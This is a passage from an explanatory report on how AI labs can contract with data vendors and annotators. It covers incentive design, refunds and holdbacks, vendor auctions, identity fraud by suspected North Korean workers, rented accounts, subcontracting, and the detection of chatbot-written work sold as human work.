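Deadlines do similar damage. A vendor that has promised 1,000 one-hour tasks in two weeks needs 25 people working 20 hours a week. If five of them leave, the remaining 20 can give each task only 48 minutes. The vendor can hire replacements in a hurry, cut the checking or be honest and tell the lab it will be late. A heavy late fee makes honesty the most expensive of these choices. The lab can avoid this by agreeing in advance to take a smaller batch on the promised date and pay for the rest when it arrives.

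### Why strong pay distorts work

Economists explained this problem in general terms long before the trade in training data existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the tasks compete for the agent's time and attention, tying pay strongly to the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, spend more time teaching for the test and less on anything it leaves out.

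In their model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each activity. The principal sees only noisy measurements and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. Suppose the principal can measure one activity perfectly and the other not at all. The best rate for the measured activity is then *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the principal of an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work, and *d* is the number of hours of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces.

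A lab might be able to measure the writing of answers but not the checking. Suppose an extra hour of writing is worth $60 to the lab and an extra hour of checking is worth $80. If each extra hour of writing displaces half an hour of checking, the best rate for writing is $60 − $80 × 0.5, or $20 an hour, a third of what the writing is worth. If it displaces three-quarters of an hour, the best rate is zero, and the lab should pay a flat wage even though it can count the answers exactly.

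A flat wage only works if people will do some careful work without extra pay, whether from interest, pride or habit. The model assumes they will, but this is less certain for an anonymous contractor whose project may end tomorrow than for a salaried colleague. The activities also have to compete for the worker's effort. A programmer who tests her code as she writes it may finish sooner because she spends less time hunting for faults, and paying her for finished programs would then encourage testing.

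Under this result, a lab can get more checking by rewarding it directly or by weakening the incentives that compete with it, for example by dropping a bonus for speed. Holmström and Milgrom also found a case for giving easily measured activities to one person and hard-to-measure ones to another. A vendor could pay writers per task and checkers by the hour, so that no one loses money by checking.

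### Paying for accuracy when AI helps

A lab could also try to measure quality itself by paying for correct answers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* works out how much this costs when annotators have a good AI assistant. In its model, the lab supplies the assistant, which gives a wrong answer with probability *w*, and the annotator decides how carefully to check. Checking more carefully takes more effort and catches more errors, with diminishing returns. Her submitted answer is wrong only if the assistant was wrong and she missed it. She knows *w* and the payment rule, and she chooses the effort that leaves her best off.

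Suppose checking one of the assistant's answers takes $2 worth of an annotator's time and always catches an error. If the assistant was right, she gets the reward for a correct answer whether or not she checked. Checking therefore earns her the reward only when the assistant was wrong, which happens with probability *w*, so the reward must be at least $2 divided by *w* to make checking worth her time. That is $10 if the assistant errs 20% of the time, $40 at 5% and $200 at 1%. The paper proves this in general for payments proportional to accuracy when the annotator is indifferent to risk.

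More complex payment rules don't remove the problem. The paper's second theorem covers any payment that depends only on which answers were correct, as long as more correct answers never reduce it. This includes bonuses above a threshold and pay for agreeing with other annotators. The payment still has to grow without limit as the assistant improves, although the proven minimum grows more slowly. The theorem also covers pay based on ordinary gold items, which are tasks with known answers that the lab secretly mixes in to test annotators. An annotator who approves everything the assistant produces will get 99 of 100 gold items right if the assistant does.

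The paper proposes that the lab plant wrong answers from the assistant in a random share of tasks and pay annotators a bonus for correcting them. If 10% of tasks contain a planted error, a $20 bonus gives the annotator an expected $2 per task, enough to make checking worthwhile. That amount is the same whether the assistant errs 20% of the time or 1%. If only 5% of tasks contain planted errors, the bonus has to be $40. Planting more errors allows smaller bonuses, but the tasks that contain them produce no new data, because the lab already knows the answers.

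The lab can make the errors by altering the assistant's answers, which is easy to do in bulk, but the alterations have to resemble real mistakes. It can also reuse mistakes that people have already corrected. These look natural, but the supply is limited.

The paper tested its payment scheme, together with a method for choosing which items to label, on survey and protein data. It estimated that a buyer could get equally precise statistics for about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. These estimates come from simulations that replace annotators with formulas and assume they all respond to pay in the same way, so they are weak evidence of what a lab would save with real people. The scheme also requires the lab to control the AI assistant that annotators use. If annotators secretly use their own chatbots, the lab's only option is to pick tasks that chatbots tend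 to get wrong, which distorts the mix of data it buys. In the data trade, the vendor pays the annotators, so the lab also has to make sure that the bonus reaches them.

### Refunds, rework and holdbacks

A refund clause can be almost worthless if it covers only the defects the lab has found. Suppose the $500,000 batch from earlier contains 5,000 tasks at $100 each, and the lab reads 100 of them and finds six that fail its requirements. A refund for those six is $600. If the contract applies the 6% failure rate to the whole batch, the refund is $30,000. That rate is a rough estimate, so the contract should say how many tasks the lab has to read before it can claim a refund.

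Having the vendor redo defective tasks is a milder penalty than refusing them. In the $135 example, a vendor that skips the checking and then has to redo the task unpaid spends $150 in total and loses $15. It is better off working carefully only if the lab sends back more than a third of the unchecked tasks, compared with 22% if the lab refuses them. If the lab also pays in full for the second attempt, the vendor makes $120 instead of the $45 it would make by working carefully, so it has an incentive to do the work badly the first time.

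It is still fair for the lab to pay for rework when the lab caused the problem. The freelancer in Bianet described constantly shifting rubrics, and a vendor shouldn't have to pay to meet a standard that changed after delivery. To tell whether it caused the problem, the lab needs a dated copy of its requirements for each batch.

A holdback is part of the price that the lab pays only after a later quality check. *Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration* (Babich and Tang, 2012) analyses a similar arrangement for manufacturers whose suppliers might secretly use inferior materials. It compares inspection, where the buyer pays on delivery if the goods pass, with deferred payment, where the buyer pays later and only if customers have found nothing wrong. In the model, deferred payment could completely stop adulteration but inspection alone could not. Combining the two was no better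 than using the better one alone.

A buyer who expects honest goods has little reason to pay for inspection, but a supplier who expects no inspection has little reason to be honest. Deferred payment avoids this problem because customers find the faults. It works less well if faults take a long time to appear. It also works less well if waiting for payment costs the supplier much more than it costs the buyer, because the supplier will add that cost to its price.

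No customer will notice a bad task in training data the way a parent notices paint flaking off a toy. Unless the lab schedules a second check, the holdback period passes and the vendor collects the withheld payment. A data holdback therefore combines deferred payment with inspection, and the finding that this combination is redundant does not carry over to training data.

On the $500,000 batch, skipping the review saves the vendor $80,000. A first check catches an unreviewed batch 10% of the time and leads to a full refund, so the vendor's expected loss is $50,000. The lab could also hold back 25% of the price, or $125,000, for six months and reread a sample at the end. If this second check catches 30% of the bad batches that the first one missed, it adds 0.9 × 0.3 × $125,000, or $33,750, to the expected loss. The total of $83,750 is slightly more than the vendor saved. With a 20% holdback,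 the total would be $77,000, and skipping the review would still be profitable. A vendor that borrows at 12% a year would pay $7,500 in interest while waiting for the $125,000, so the lab should expect to pay about 1.5% more for the batch.

A holdback also shifts the burden of proof to the vendor. A lab that wants a refund has to prove a breach, but a lab that still holds the money can decline to pay. This makes the penalty easier to apply but also easier to abuse, so a vendor will reasonably ask for a neutral person to settle disagreements.

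The vendor may in turn delay its annotators' pay. Outlier's terms already allow it to delay or suspend payments during an investigation, and Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* quotes a clause that lets Outlier withhold "some or all amounts accrued" after finding a violation. If the lab holds back a quarter of the price and the vendor holds back a quarter of every annotator's pay, careful annotators wait six months for money they have earned, and some will leave. The lab can require the vendor to pay annotators on time even if the lab never releases the holdback.

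### Repeat business

The prospect of further orders can deter a vendor more than any clause in the contract. Suppose the vendor expects to earn another $400,000 in profit from the same lab. If the lab catches it hiding bad work, it loses that profit as well as the $500,000 refund, so *L* is $900,000. Honest review is now more profitable once the chance of detection exceeds about 9% ($80,000 divided by $900,000), instead of 16%. A 10% chance of detection, which was too low to deter the vendor without the future orders, is now just enough. At Mercor's reported gross margin of 33%, a vendor would earn $400,000 in gross profit from between two and three more batches of this size, so the relationship doesn't have to be long.

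Klein and Leffler showed that this depends on the price. The vendor protects the relationship only if it earns more from this lab than it could earn elsewhere with the same people. A lab that bargains the price down to the vendor's cost removes that incentive, so a price somewhat above the lowest bid can buy quality even if the extra money pays for no extra work.

Their model also assumes that a cheated buyer tells all the others at no cost, so a cheating seller loses its entire market. AI labs compete and keep quiet about their suppliers, so a vendor caught by one lab may carry on selling to the rest. This makes *L* smaller than it would be in a market where buyers warn each other.

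The threat does little to deter a vendor that expects to lose the client anyway. Its future profit from that lab is zero whether it cheats or not, so *L* falls back to the $500,000 refund, the threshold returns to 16%, and cheating is profitable again at 10% detection. Uncertainty about keeping the client also weakens the threat. If the vendor has a 50% chance of keeping the client, honesty preserves only $200,000 of expected profit, so *L* is $700,000. The expected loss at 10% detection is then $70,000, which is less than the $80,000 saved by cheating. At that detection rate, cheating stops being profitable only if the vendor believes it is at least 75% likely to keep the client.

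Vendors often have reason to doubt that better data will keep a customer. It probably would not have kept Google as a customer of Scale after Meta bought its stake, or Meta as a customer of Mercor after Mercor's security breach. Many projects also end without warning. A consultant for the Russian search company Yandex told Bianet that his team of 30 learned by email that their two-year project was over. Annotators who have been through this will not expect good work to gain them much on the next project.

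A vendor may also find it easy to replace the client. Brendan Foody of Mercor has claimed that demand from AI labs is three to four times what his company can supply, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, Mercor could soon move annotators from a lost contract to work for another lab. Most of the $400,000 would then be profit that Mercor could make elsewhere.

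A lab should inspect most closely when its relationship with the vendor is weakest. The last batches before a contract ends need more checking and a larger holdback, as does any batch in progress when the lab or the vendor changes owner. Regularly using a second vendor also makes the lab's threat to leave believable.

### Choosing a vendor by auction

Refunds, holdbacks and the promise of further orders give incentives to a vendor the lab has already chosen. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) studies how to choose a vendor when each one privately knows its costs and the quality of its data. The buyer wants to estimate a quantity, such as how often people agree with a model's answers. Quality is a single number, *V*, that measures how noisy a vendor's data is, so lower is better. The error of an estimate from *n* labels is proportional to *V*/*n*.

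Each vendor states a price and its own *V*. The buyer multiplies the two to get the price per unit of information, and the lowest score wins. Suppose vendor A asks $10 per label with a *V* of 2, and vendor B asks $6 with a *V* of 4. A scores 20 and B scores 24, so A wins despite its higher price. As in a second-price auction, the winner's pay depends on the runner-up's score. A gets B's score of 24 divided by A's *V* of 2, or $12 per label. The buyer uses a formula that weighs accuracy against cost to decide how many labels to order. If it orders 1,000, A receives $12,000 and spends $10,000 producing them.

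If the buyer knows each vendor's *V*, a vendor can do no better than state its true cost. If the buyer has to take the vendor's word for *V*, vendors have a reason to understate it. If A claims a *V* of 1.5, its score falls to 15 and it still wins. The formula now sets a price of $16 per label for 750 labels. A receives the same $12,000 but spends only $7,500, so its profit rises from $2,000 to $4,500, and the lab gets less information than it thinks.

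Hu and colleagues therefore add a check after delivery. The buyer estimates *V* from the data and pays nothing if the data is noisier than the vendor claimed. If this check were perfect, honesty would again be the vendor's best policy. But the buyer has a limited number of labels, so an honest vendor's data will look noisier than it really is about half the time, and applying the check literally would void those contracts. The buyer should therefore void a contract only when the data is clearly worse than promised.

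Even with a lenient check, an honest vendor claims slightly worse quality than it has and raises its price to cover the risk of a wrongful failure. If that risk is 5%, a vendor with a cost of $10 charges $10.53. Hu and colleagues prove that such nearly honest bids are close to the best a vendor can do, and that the distortions in claimed quality and price shrink towards zero as the purchase grows. If measurement errors are well behaved, the distortions shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of (log *n*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of labels. That square root is about 0.08 for 1,000 labels and 0.01 for 100,000.

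Much of this model does not fit a lab buying essays by lawyers. The model treats each vendor's quality as fixed, so the auction helps a lab find a good vendor but does nothing to stop that vendor from cutting corners afterwards. A single number also cannot describe a legal argument. A check that measures only how much answers vary could pass a batch written by one chatbot, because its answers might agree closely. The auction is best suited to large orders of simple ratings that feed into a statistic, but the lesson about lenient checks applies to any penalty that depends on a noisy measurement.

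### The case against harsh penalties

Under the rule *s* > *p* × *L*, doubling the penalty *L* halves the detection rate *p* needed to keep a vendor honest. A lab may therefore want to make *L* very large, because adding a clause to a contract costs nothing, while checking data costs money. For example, it could demand ten times the price of any batch that turns out to be bad. Gary Becker made the general argument in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a higher fine can replace some of the spending on catching offenders.

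Careful vendors would be the first to object to a penalty of ten times the price, which is $5 million on a $500,000 batch. If there is a 2% chance that the lab will penalize a good batch, the vendor expects to lose $100,000 out of a gross profit of about $165,000, so it will raise its price or decline the work. A vendor with only $200,000 in the bank can't lose more than that, so the clause does little to deter it. As in Akerlof's used-car market, the harsh contract tends to drive out the suppliers that the buyer most wants to keep.

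Large penalties also give vendors more reason to dispute them. Few vendors would argue over a $600 refund, but most would hire a lawyer over $5 million, and many quality standards are worded vaguely enough for the lawyer to contest. The lab's reviewers may also hesitate to fail a batch if doing so could bankrupt a supplier, so raising the penalty can lower the chance of detection.

The platforms' treatment of annotators gives some idea of what happens when one side alone can decide to impose a severe penalty. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an Outlier worker in India says the company suspended his account for an unspecified policy breach when it owed him $20 to $30, gave him no proper answer and paid him nothing. In a Trustpilot review mentioned by Dagens PS, another worker denied cheating and said the platform had closed the account with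 $3,000 unpaid. Both accounts are one-sided, and platforms do have to deal with real cheats, but Scale has banned nearly 1,000 contractors by mistake.

Harsh penalties also discourage vendors from admitting mistakes. Suppose a vendor discovers after delivery that 300 of the 5,000 tasks in a batch are spam. If admitting it means refunding the whole batch, the vendor loses $500,000. If it stays quiet, it has a 10% chance of losing $900,000, an expected loss of $90,000, so staying quiet is cheaper. If the contract requires a vendor that comes forward to refund only the 300 tasks, admitting the mistake costs $30,000 and is the better choice. But if the lab has only a 3% chance of noticing so few bad tasks, the expected loss from staying quiet falls to $27,000. The lab would then have to ask for less, perhaps only for replacement tasks, which cost the vendor about $20,000 to make. The offer has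 to end when the lab starts asking questions, or vendors will wait until then to admit anything.

Heavy penalties are easier to defend for breaches that a careful vendor could hardly commit by accident. A lab may misjudge a valuation, but it's much less likely to be wrong about a forged degree certificate or an undisclosed subcontractor. For these breaches, the contract can require the vendor to forfeit the whole price and end the relationship, while ordinary defects are handled with refunds and rework.

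## Checking who is doing the work

A contract can set severe penalties for forged degree certificates or undisclosed subcontractors, but they apply only if somebody finds out. Client labs mostly leave the checking to the vendor, whose promise that it vets its experts may cover very little. That promise is easier to judge when split into four questions: whether the expert is a real person, holds the degree or licence they claim, can do the task, and is the one doing it today. A vendor that checks only the first three, even if it does so well, can still deliver work done by someone else.

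| Question | Available checks | Cost | How the checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she real? | Identity document, compared with a live image of her face | A few minutes each, plus the duty to protect the copies | Forged document with a real person's details; a real person who lends her face |
| Does she hold the degree or licence? | Search of a professional register; confirmation from the university | Little for a public register, sometimes days of waiting for a university | The applicant borrows a real specialist's name |
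| Can she do the task? | Live interview; paid skills test | A specialist's time to interview and mark, plus the applicant's pay | Somebody else takes the test, or the questions leak |
| Is she doing it today? | Repeat face checks; login and payment records | Small each time, but it continues as long as the work does | The account's owner stays on hand to pass the check |

The checks also have to concern the same person. A medical register can confirm that a Dr Smith has a licence, but not that the applicant is Dr Smith. In the Bulba case nobody verified degrees, but a register search alone wouldn't have stopped an applicant who used a real graduate's name. The vendor has to match the register entry to an identity document, the document to the applicant's face, and the face to whoever logs in. Even then, a real specialist can paste in a chatbot's answers.

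### Suspected North Korean workers at Mercor

North Korea earns money abroad through skilled programmers who work remotely under false identities. Five former Mercor employees said staff had suspected since November 2024 that some of these programmers were working for the company. Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, a Croatian version of its April 2026 article, gives the fullest account. Some of the suspects allegedly worked on projects for American labs such as Anthropic. Staff called them "NK" and considered them among the best at programming tasks, and one source said they worked up to 80 hours a week.

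One of the first suspects was a project manager whom Mercor trusted with a lot of responsibility. The company fired this person after its fraud-detection systems supported the suspicion. A former employee who reviewed videos of job interviews expected to see people in their home offices, but one video showed what looked like a workplace, with several people in the background wearing identical headsets. Another candidate's video showed the same scene from a different angle.

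The videos are good evidence that candidates were sharing an office, but weak evidence of their nationality, because an outsourcing firm secretly using the platform would look much the same. The sources are anonymous, and Forbes does not report that a court or government agency has confirmed any of the cases. Mercor set up an anti-fraud team, now uses the identity verification company Persona, and claims that its detection systems are among the best in the industry.

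If the suspicion is right, some of these workers delivered excellent data, and a lab that looked only at quality would have kept them. The former staff worried that operatives could see what kinds of data AI companies value most, which the labs treat as a trade secret. Paying such operatives can also break the law in countries including Japan, South Korea and the United States, according to IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning from several governments.

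Mercor's pay rules may have made managers less keen to check who was doing the work. Until October 2025, the leads who managed project budgets and hired the experts earned 5% in cash and 10% in equity on projects with margins above 30%. Such a lead would probably have reduced her own pay by removing a fast, brilliant programmer. Mercor then replaced these commissions with bonuses based on performance ratings.

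### How impostors got hired

Court cases describe the method in more detail, though the victims were ordinary employers, not data vendors. Kejia Wang of New Jersey pleaded guilty in September 2025 to running part of one scheme, and the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang* sets out the charges. In December 2022, somebody using the identity of "Thomas H.", a real American, applied to a Californian software firm. The applicant sent a forged driving licence and Social Security card, and started work as an engineer the next month.

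The new engineer claimed to live in California but had his work laptop sent to Wang's house in New Jersey. An accomplice installed remote-desktop software on it so that somebody overseas could use it while it stayed in the United States. Over the next 15 months or so, the firm paid almost $199,000 in wages. The US bank details it had on file led to a money-transfer account in another person's name. The firm could easily have asked why someone living in California needed a laptop sent to New Jersey.

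A background check would probably not have helped. One conspirator used an online background-check service to look up more than 700 Americans, including 39 whose identities the group then used. The group could check that a person's details were correct before an employer did.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) reports that the group used at least 80 stolen identities to place workers at more than 100 American companies, earning North Korea more than $5 million. Wang received a nine-year prison sentence. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes a separate case, in which Christina Chapman received eight and a half years for helping to place workers at more than 300 companies. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond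 IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reports that the same workers now use false identities in healthcare and sales, so vendors that recruit doctors or salespeople may face this problem too.

A live interview catches some impostors, but the schemes have adapted. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a recruit with no technical skills whose job was to attend interviews and client meetings because she spoke English well, while others in the group did the programming. AI can also make a North Korean accent sound American during a live call, according to Fortune (2026). If an interviewer insists on video, an accomplice may appear on camera while the real worker blames technical trouble and moves the conversation to the phone or a chat, according to CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*.

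The Korea Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms* describes a company that missed a deception because four different employees had held the interviews. Having the same employee at every stage takes little effort, as does asking about everyday life. One of that company's applicants claimed to live in Jersey City but could say only that there wasn't much to do there, although Manhattan is just across the river. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case, in which a candidate described a hurricane that the interviewers had made up.

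### Why half of those flagged may be genuine

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a vendor and 5% of them are fake. An identity check catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the genuine applicants. It catches 450 of the 500 fakes and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 genuine people, so 51% of the 925 people flagged are genuine. It passes 9,075 people, of whom 50, or about 0.6%, are fake.

A vendor that rejects everyone it flags turns away roughly one honest person for each impostor. It could instead interview all 925 people it flagged. At half an hour each and $60 an hour for the interviewer, this would cost $27,750, or less than $3 per original applicant. If the interviewer judges nine people in ten correctly, the number of honest people turned away falls from 475 to about 48. However, the interviewer also lets in 45 impostors that the first check had caught, which raises the share of impostors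 among those accepted to about 1%.

The result depends heavily on how many applicants are fake, which vendors rarely know. The start-up Endorsed estimates that half of remote IT applications show signs of North Korean fraud (Gerut, 2026, *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*). Such signs do not prove fraud, and IT jobs are a favourite target, so the figure for lawyers writing rubrics is probably much lower. If half of the 10,000 applicants were fake, about 95% of the people the same check flagged would be fake, but so would almost 10% of those it passed.

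Fifty fakes among 9,075 people make up about 0.6% of the group, but they would do about 2% of the work if they worked 80 hours a week, like the suspects at Mercor, and everyone else worked 20. CMOtech UK reports that an operator whose false identity has been exposed can replace it and keep applying. If each attempt is independent and has a 90% chance of being caught, someone who tries seven times has about a 52% chance of getting through at least once. Nisos, a security firm that investigated one group, found that the group bought stolen identities from brokers for $20 to $200 per item.

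### Bought and rented accounts

An account that has passed the sign-up checks is worth money to somebody who would fail them. Suppose a project open only to people in the United States pays $50 an hour. A person abroad who could otherwise earn $10 might rent an American's account for 40% of the pay. The renter then makes $30 an hour and the owner makes $20 without working, so neither has a reason to report the other. A vendor that shuts out whole countries, as Remotasks did, probably increases demand in the online account trade that AlgorithmWatch found.

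The governments' joint alert lists signs that platforms can look for in their own records:

- several accounts that use the same identity document or internet address
- one account that several internet addresses use within a short time
- an account holder whose name doesn't match the name on the payment account
- frequent changes to contact or bank details
- unusually long logins or implausibly high working hours

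These signs are better for detecting bought accounts than rented ones. A buyer usually has to change the bank details to get paid, but a renter can leave them alone and have the owner pass on the money. IC3 describes people who lend their bank accounts to North Korean workers for a fee. When the owner receives the money, the name on the bank account matches the name on the work account, and the owner can still show her face on camera whenever the vendor asks.

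Checking at random moments makes it harder to rent out an account, because the owner has to be available whenever the renter works. Suppose the vendor asks for a live picture once a week, with a few minutes to respond, and the owner responds in time half the time. She has a 94% chance of missing at least one of four checks. But an honest annotator may also miss a check because she is away from her desk. If she misses 2% of her checks, she has a 64% chance of missing at least one in 50 weeks. A single miss should therefore lead to another check, not a ban.

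Fraudsters can also take over an account without the owner's help. In Fortune (2025), Bojan Simic, founder of the identity-verification firm Hypr, describes how fraudsters find new employees' start dates on LinkedIn, then call the company's service desk with an AI-disguised voice and ask for a reset. Anyone recovering an account should therefore have to pass the same identity check as a new applicant.

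### Bonuses for recruiting

A vendor that has to find thousands of people quickly may pay its annotators to refer others. If it pays $200 as soon as a recruit passes the sign-up checks, the referrer earns the money even if the recruit used a stolen identity or never does any decent work. The bonus also gives referrers a reason to coach friends through the entry test.

The vendor could instead pay the bonus after a recruit's first 20 hours of work have passed a review. Referrers would then have a reason to think about who can do the job. The reviewer must not be paid for growing the workforce, or she will be tempted to pass work that should fail. The vendor's own recruiters need to be paid in the same way, since a target of 500 sign-ups a month gives them no reason to check each recruit carefully.

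When a vendor finds a fake worker, it should use its referral records to first recheck whoever referred him and anyone he referred. Nisos found that members of the group it investigated had given employment references for each other's false identities. The vendor shouldn't ban anyone outright over a referral, because people can refer acquaintances in good faith.

### Undeclared subcontracting

Sometimes the people behind the accounts are all real but work for a firm the client lab has never heard of. Because some subcontracting is legitimate, it also gives impostors a plausible excuse. When a payment company asked Wang why his firm had received money for "Wandee C.", he replied that "Wandee C." was an employee whom the firm had outsourced to the client. The firm had no employees, and "Wandee C." was another stolen identity.

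No one seems to have measured how often data vendors pass on work without permission. The closest evidence comes from clothing factories. Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2020), in *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, studied 32,477 orders that 226 factories delivered to 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014. The orders went through an intermediary, which kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection. Of these orders, 36.4% counted as unauthorised subcontracting, meaning that the supplier sent the order, without telling the buyer, to a factory that wasn't on the list.

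Most factories (128) never subcontracted orders without authorisation, 26 did it with every order, and 72 did it with some. The 26 were small and had only about 6% of all orders. More than 80% of the unauthorised orders came from the 72 factories that handled other orders properly, so a buyer who checked one order and found it being made where it should be could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the factory.

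The best predictor of whether a factory would pass on an order without permission was whether it had done so with the previous order. If it had, the probability was about 31 percentage points higher. The study suggests that a factory with too much work may stay overloaded for a while, that it may decide on several similar orders together, or both. The probability was also about 3 points higher when the buyer paid 25% less than the factory usually received for that type of product, and about 8 points lower when the buyer was a major brand with its own shops.

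Short deadlines did not predict subcontracting, despite the common belief that rushed suppliers farm out their work. Orders with longer deadlines were slightly more likely to be subcontracted. The study's explanation is that long deadlines usually belong to plain garments, which small informal workshops can make. If data vendors behave similarly, a lab should worry about simple rating tasks as well as urgent ones. But the data trade has no close equivalent to a T-shirt order placed six months ahead, and a vendor that has to fill a project in a week may well behave differently.

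Caro and colleagues tested whether buyers could have predicted subcontracting by using data from earlier months to predict it in later ones. A simple model that used each factory's record classified more than 82% of the later orders correctly. Without that record, using only details such as price and deadline, the model classified between 51% and 67% correctly, at most a few points better than always guessing that the supplier had not subcontracted the order. A lab can therefore learn more by recording every case of subcontracting it discovers for each vendor than by studying the terms of each order.

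The study covers one line of business at one intermediary, mostly cheap clothing for lesser-known North American brands, and does not generalise to the whole industry. It also had an advantage a lab would lack. The intermediary's staff already visited every order to check quality, and the suppliers told them where the work was being done. The suppliers faced no penalty for this and did not know their answers were being recorded. A vendor that could lose the whole payment for a batch will be much less open.

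The lab can make it easier for vendors to disclose subcontracting by approving subcontractors in advance, quickly and with few demands. In the clothing study, suppliers did tell buyers about subcontractors that were on the approved list.

### When a skills test beats a credential

A credential is indirect evidence that someone can do the work. A doctorate in finance shows that a university judged them competent in a related subject, perhaps 20 years ago, but not that they can write rubrics for chatbots. A paid test on tasks like those the lab ordered measures that ability more directly.

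Suppose a competent annotator gets 85% of test tasks right and an unqualified one gets 50%. If the pass mark is 7 out of 10, about 95% of competent people pass, but so do 17% of the unqualified. With 20 tasks and a pass mark of 14, about 98% of competent people and 6% of the unqualified pass. If each task takes six minutes and the vendor pays $90 an hour, the longer test costs $180 per person. Testing 50 applicants costs $9,000 before marking, less than 2% of the price of a $500,000 batch. An unpaid test would be cheaper, but specialists with plenty of other work would be the first to refuse it.

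A skills test is better evidence than a credential when someone can mark it reliably, as with programming, and its tasks resemble the paid ones. Credentials are better when the marking is doubtful or rare mistakes matter most. A twenty-question test can't cover every dangerous drug interaction, but years of supervised practice may have taught a doctor about many of them. If the lab intends to say that licensed physicians wrote its data, it needs to check their licences, however well they do on the test.

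A test also doesn't verify an applicant's identity. The suspected operatives at Mercor would have passed almost any programming test, and other applicants can hire a better programmer to take the test for them. The person who marks the test can make this harder by holding a ten-minute video call in which the applicant explains two of her answers and changes one. This won't help much if the better programmer also takes the call, so the vendor should compare the face on camera with the identity document and with the faces seen in later checks.

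### The cost to honest workers

A vendor that checks identities carefully ends up holding passport scans, face photos and interview recordings. After a security breach at Mercor in 2026, a hacking group published samples of what it said was stolen data. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the stolen data appears to include identity documents and workers' face and voice data, although Mercor hasn't confirmed how much the hackers took. Contractors have filed at least six lawsuits over the breach. Workers can't change their faces the way they can change a leaked password, and impostors can use stolen documents to pass another vendor's identity check.

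The vendor can limit the damage by having a specialist firm check the document, keeping only the result and the date, and deleting the images after a short period for appeals. This makes later disputes harder to settle and moves some of the risk to the specialist firm. The client lab seldom needs the documents. It can ask the vendor to label every task with a permanent code for the person who did it, and to state which checks that person has passed. Anthropic could have used these codes to notice, without learning anyone's name, if one man was doing most of the work on a project that was supposed to draw on several experts.

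Strict checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Flatmates may share an internet address, and a married woman's bank account may be in a different name from her passport. The joint alert advises employers to watch for profiles with unnatural phrasing, but it also warns that North Korean workers can use language models to write convincing ones. Unnatural phrasing may now flag more honest people who write imperfect English without a language model than impostors. The alert treats a combination of signs as grounds for suspicion, not proof.

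Such errors can be large, as when Scale mistakenly banned nearly 1,000 contractors. A vendor with thousands of applicants waiting loses little by rejecting an honest one, so it has little reason to correct its mistakes unless the client lab asks it to. The lab can require the vendor to give a reason for each exclusion, have a person review appeals within a few days, and pay for accepted work in the meantime unless the law forbids it. The lab should also ask how many appeals succeed. If half do, the vendor's check is too unreliable to use without a second review.

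## Finding machine-written work sold as human work

An annotator can pass every identity check and skills test and still paste the question into a chatbot. Suppose a specialist earns $90 for a written answer that takes her an hour. If a chatbot drafts it and she spends 15 minutes editing, she earns $360 an hour. Hourly pay doesn't remove the temptation, because she can still bill the full hour for those 15 minutes of work.

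Money isn't the only reason people use AI for paid work. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of people who take paid studies on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit participants. About two-thirds said they had never used AI to answer open-ended questions. Those who had used it mostly wanted help expressing their thoughts.

Signing a promise not to use AI does not reliably stop people from using it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied applicants to an American master's programme in public policy who had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, 56% of them submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as mainly AI-written.

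### Better-looking work, worth less

Machine-written work often looks better than honest work, so a reviewer who reads answers one at a time will tend to prefer it. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked people to summarise medical abstracts. The summaries that looked AI-written kept 40% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31% for the others. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, participants who had apparently outsourced their answers to chatbots outscored honest ones by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the largest gap puts the average cheat ahead of about 93% of honest participants.

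A lab that buys chatbot answers sold as human work could have generated them itself for a few cents. It also gets a narrower range of opinion. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy. Each suspected AI answer typically covered four themes and each of the others only one, yet the AI answers were more alike. About 30% of the people who seemed to write their own answers wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 11% of the suspected AI users. A lab that trained a model on the AI answers would be training it on a chatbot's description of what people want.

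Machine-written work does the most harm in preference ratings, because the annotator's judgement is all the lab is buying. If annotators ask a chatbot which of two answers is better, the lab trains its model to write answers that chatbot rates highly, and the chatbot may be the lab's own. Annotators who consult the same chatbot also tend to agree with each other, which inflates the vendor's quality figures.

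### The ban on OpenAI projects

Cox (2026) reported the dismissals on OpenAI projects in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the technology site 404 Media. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on projects that improve OpenAI's models. Some of these projects employ more than 10,000 people. One document bans contractors from using AI for the work. Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs over it, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught".

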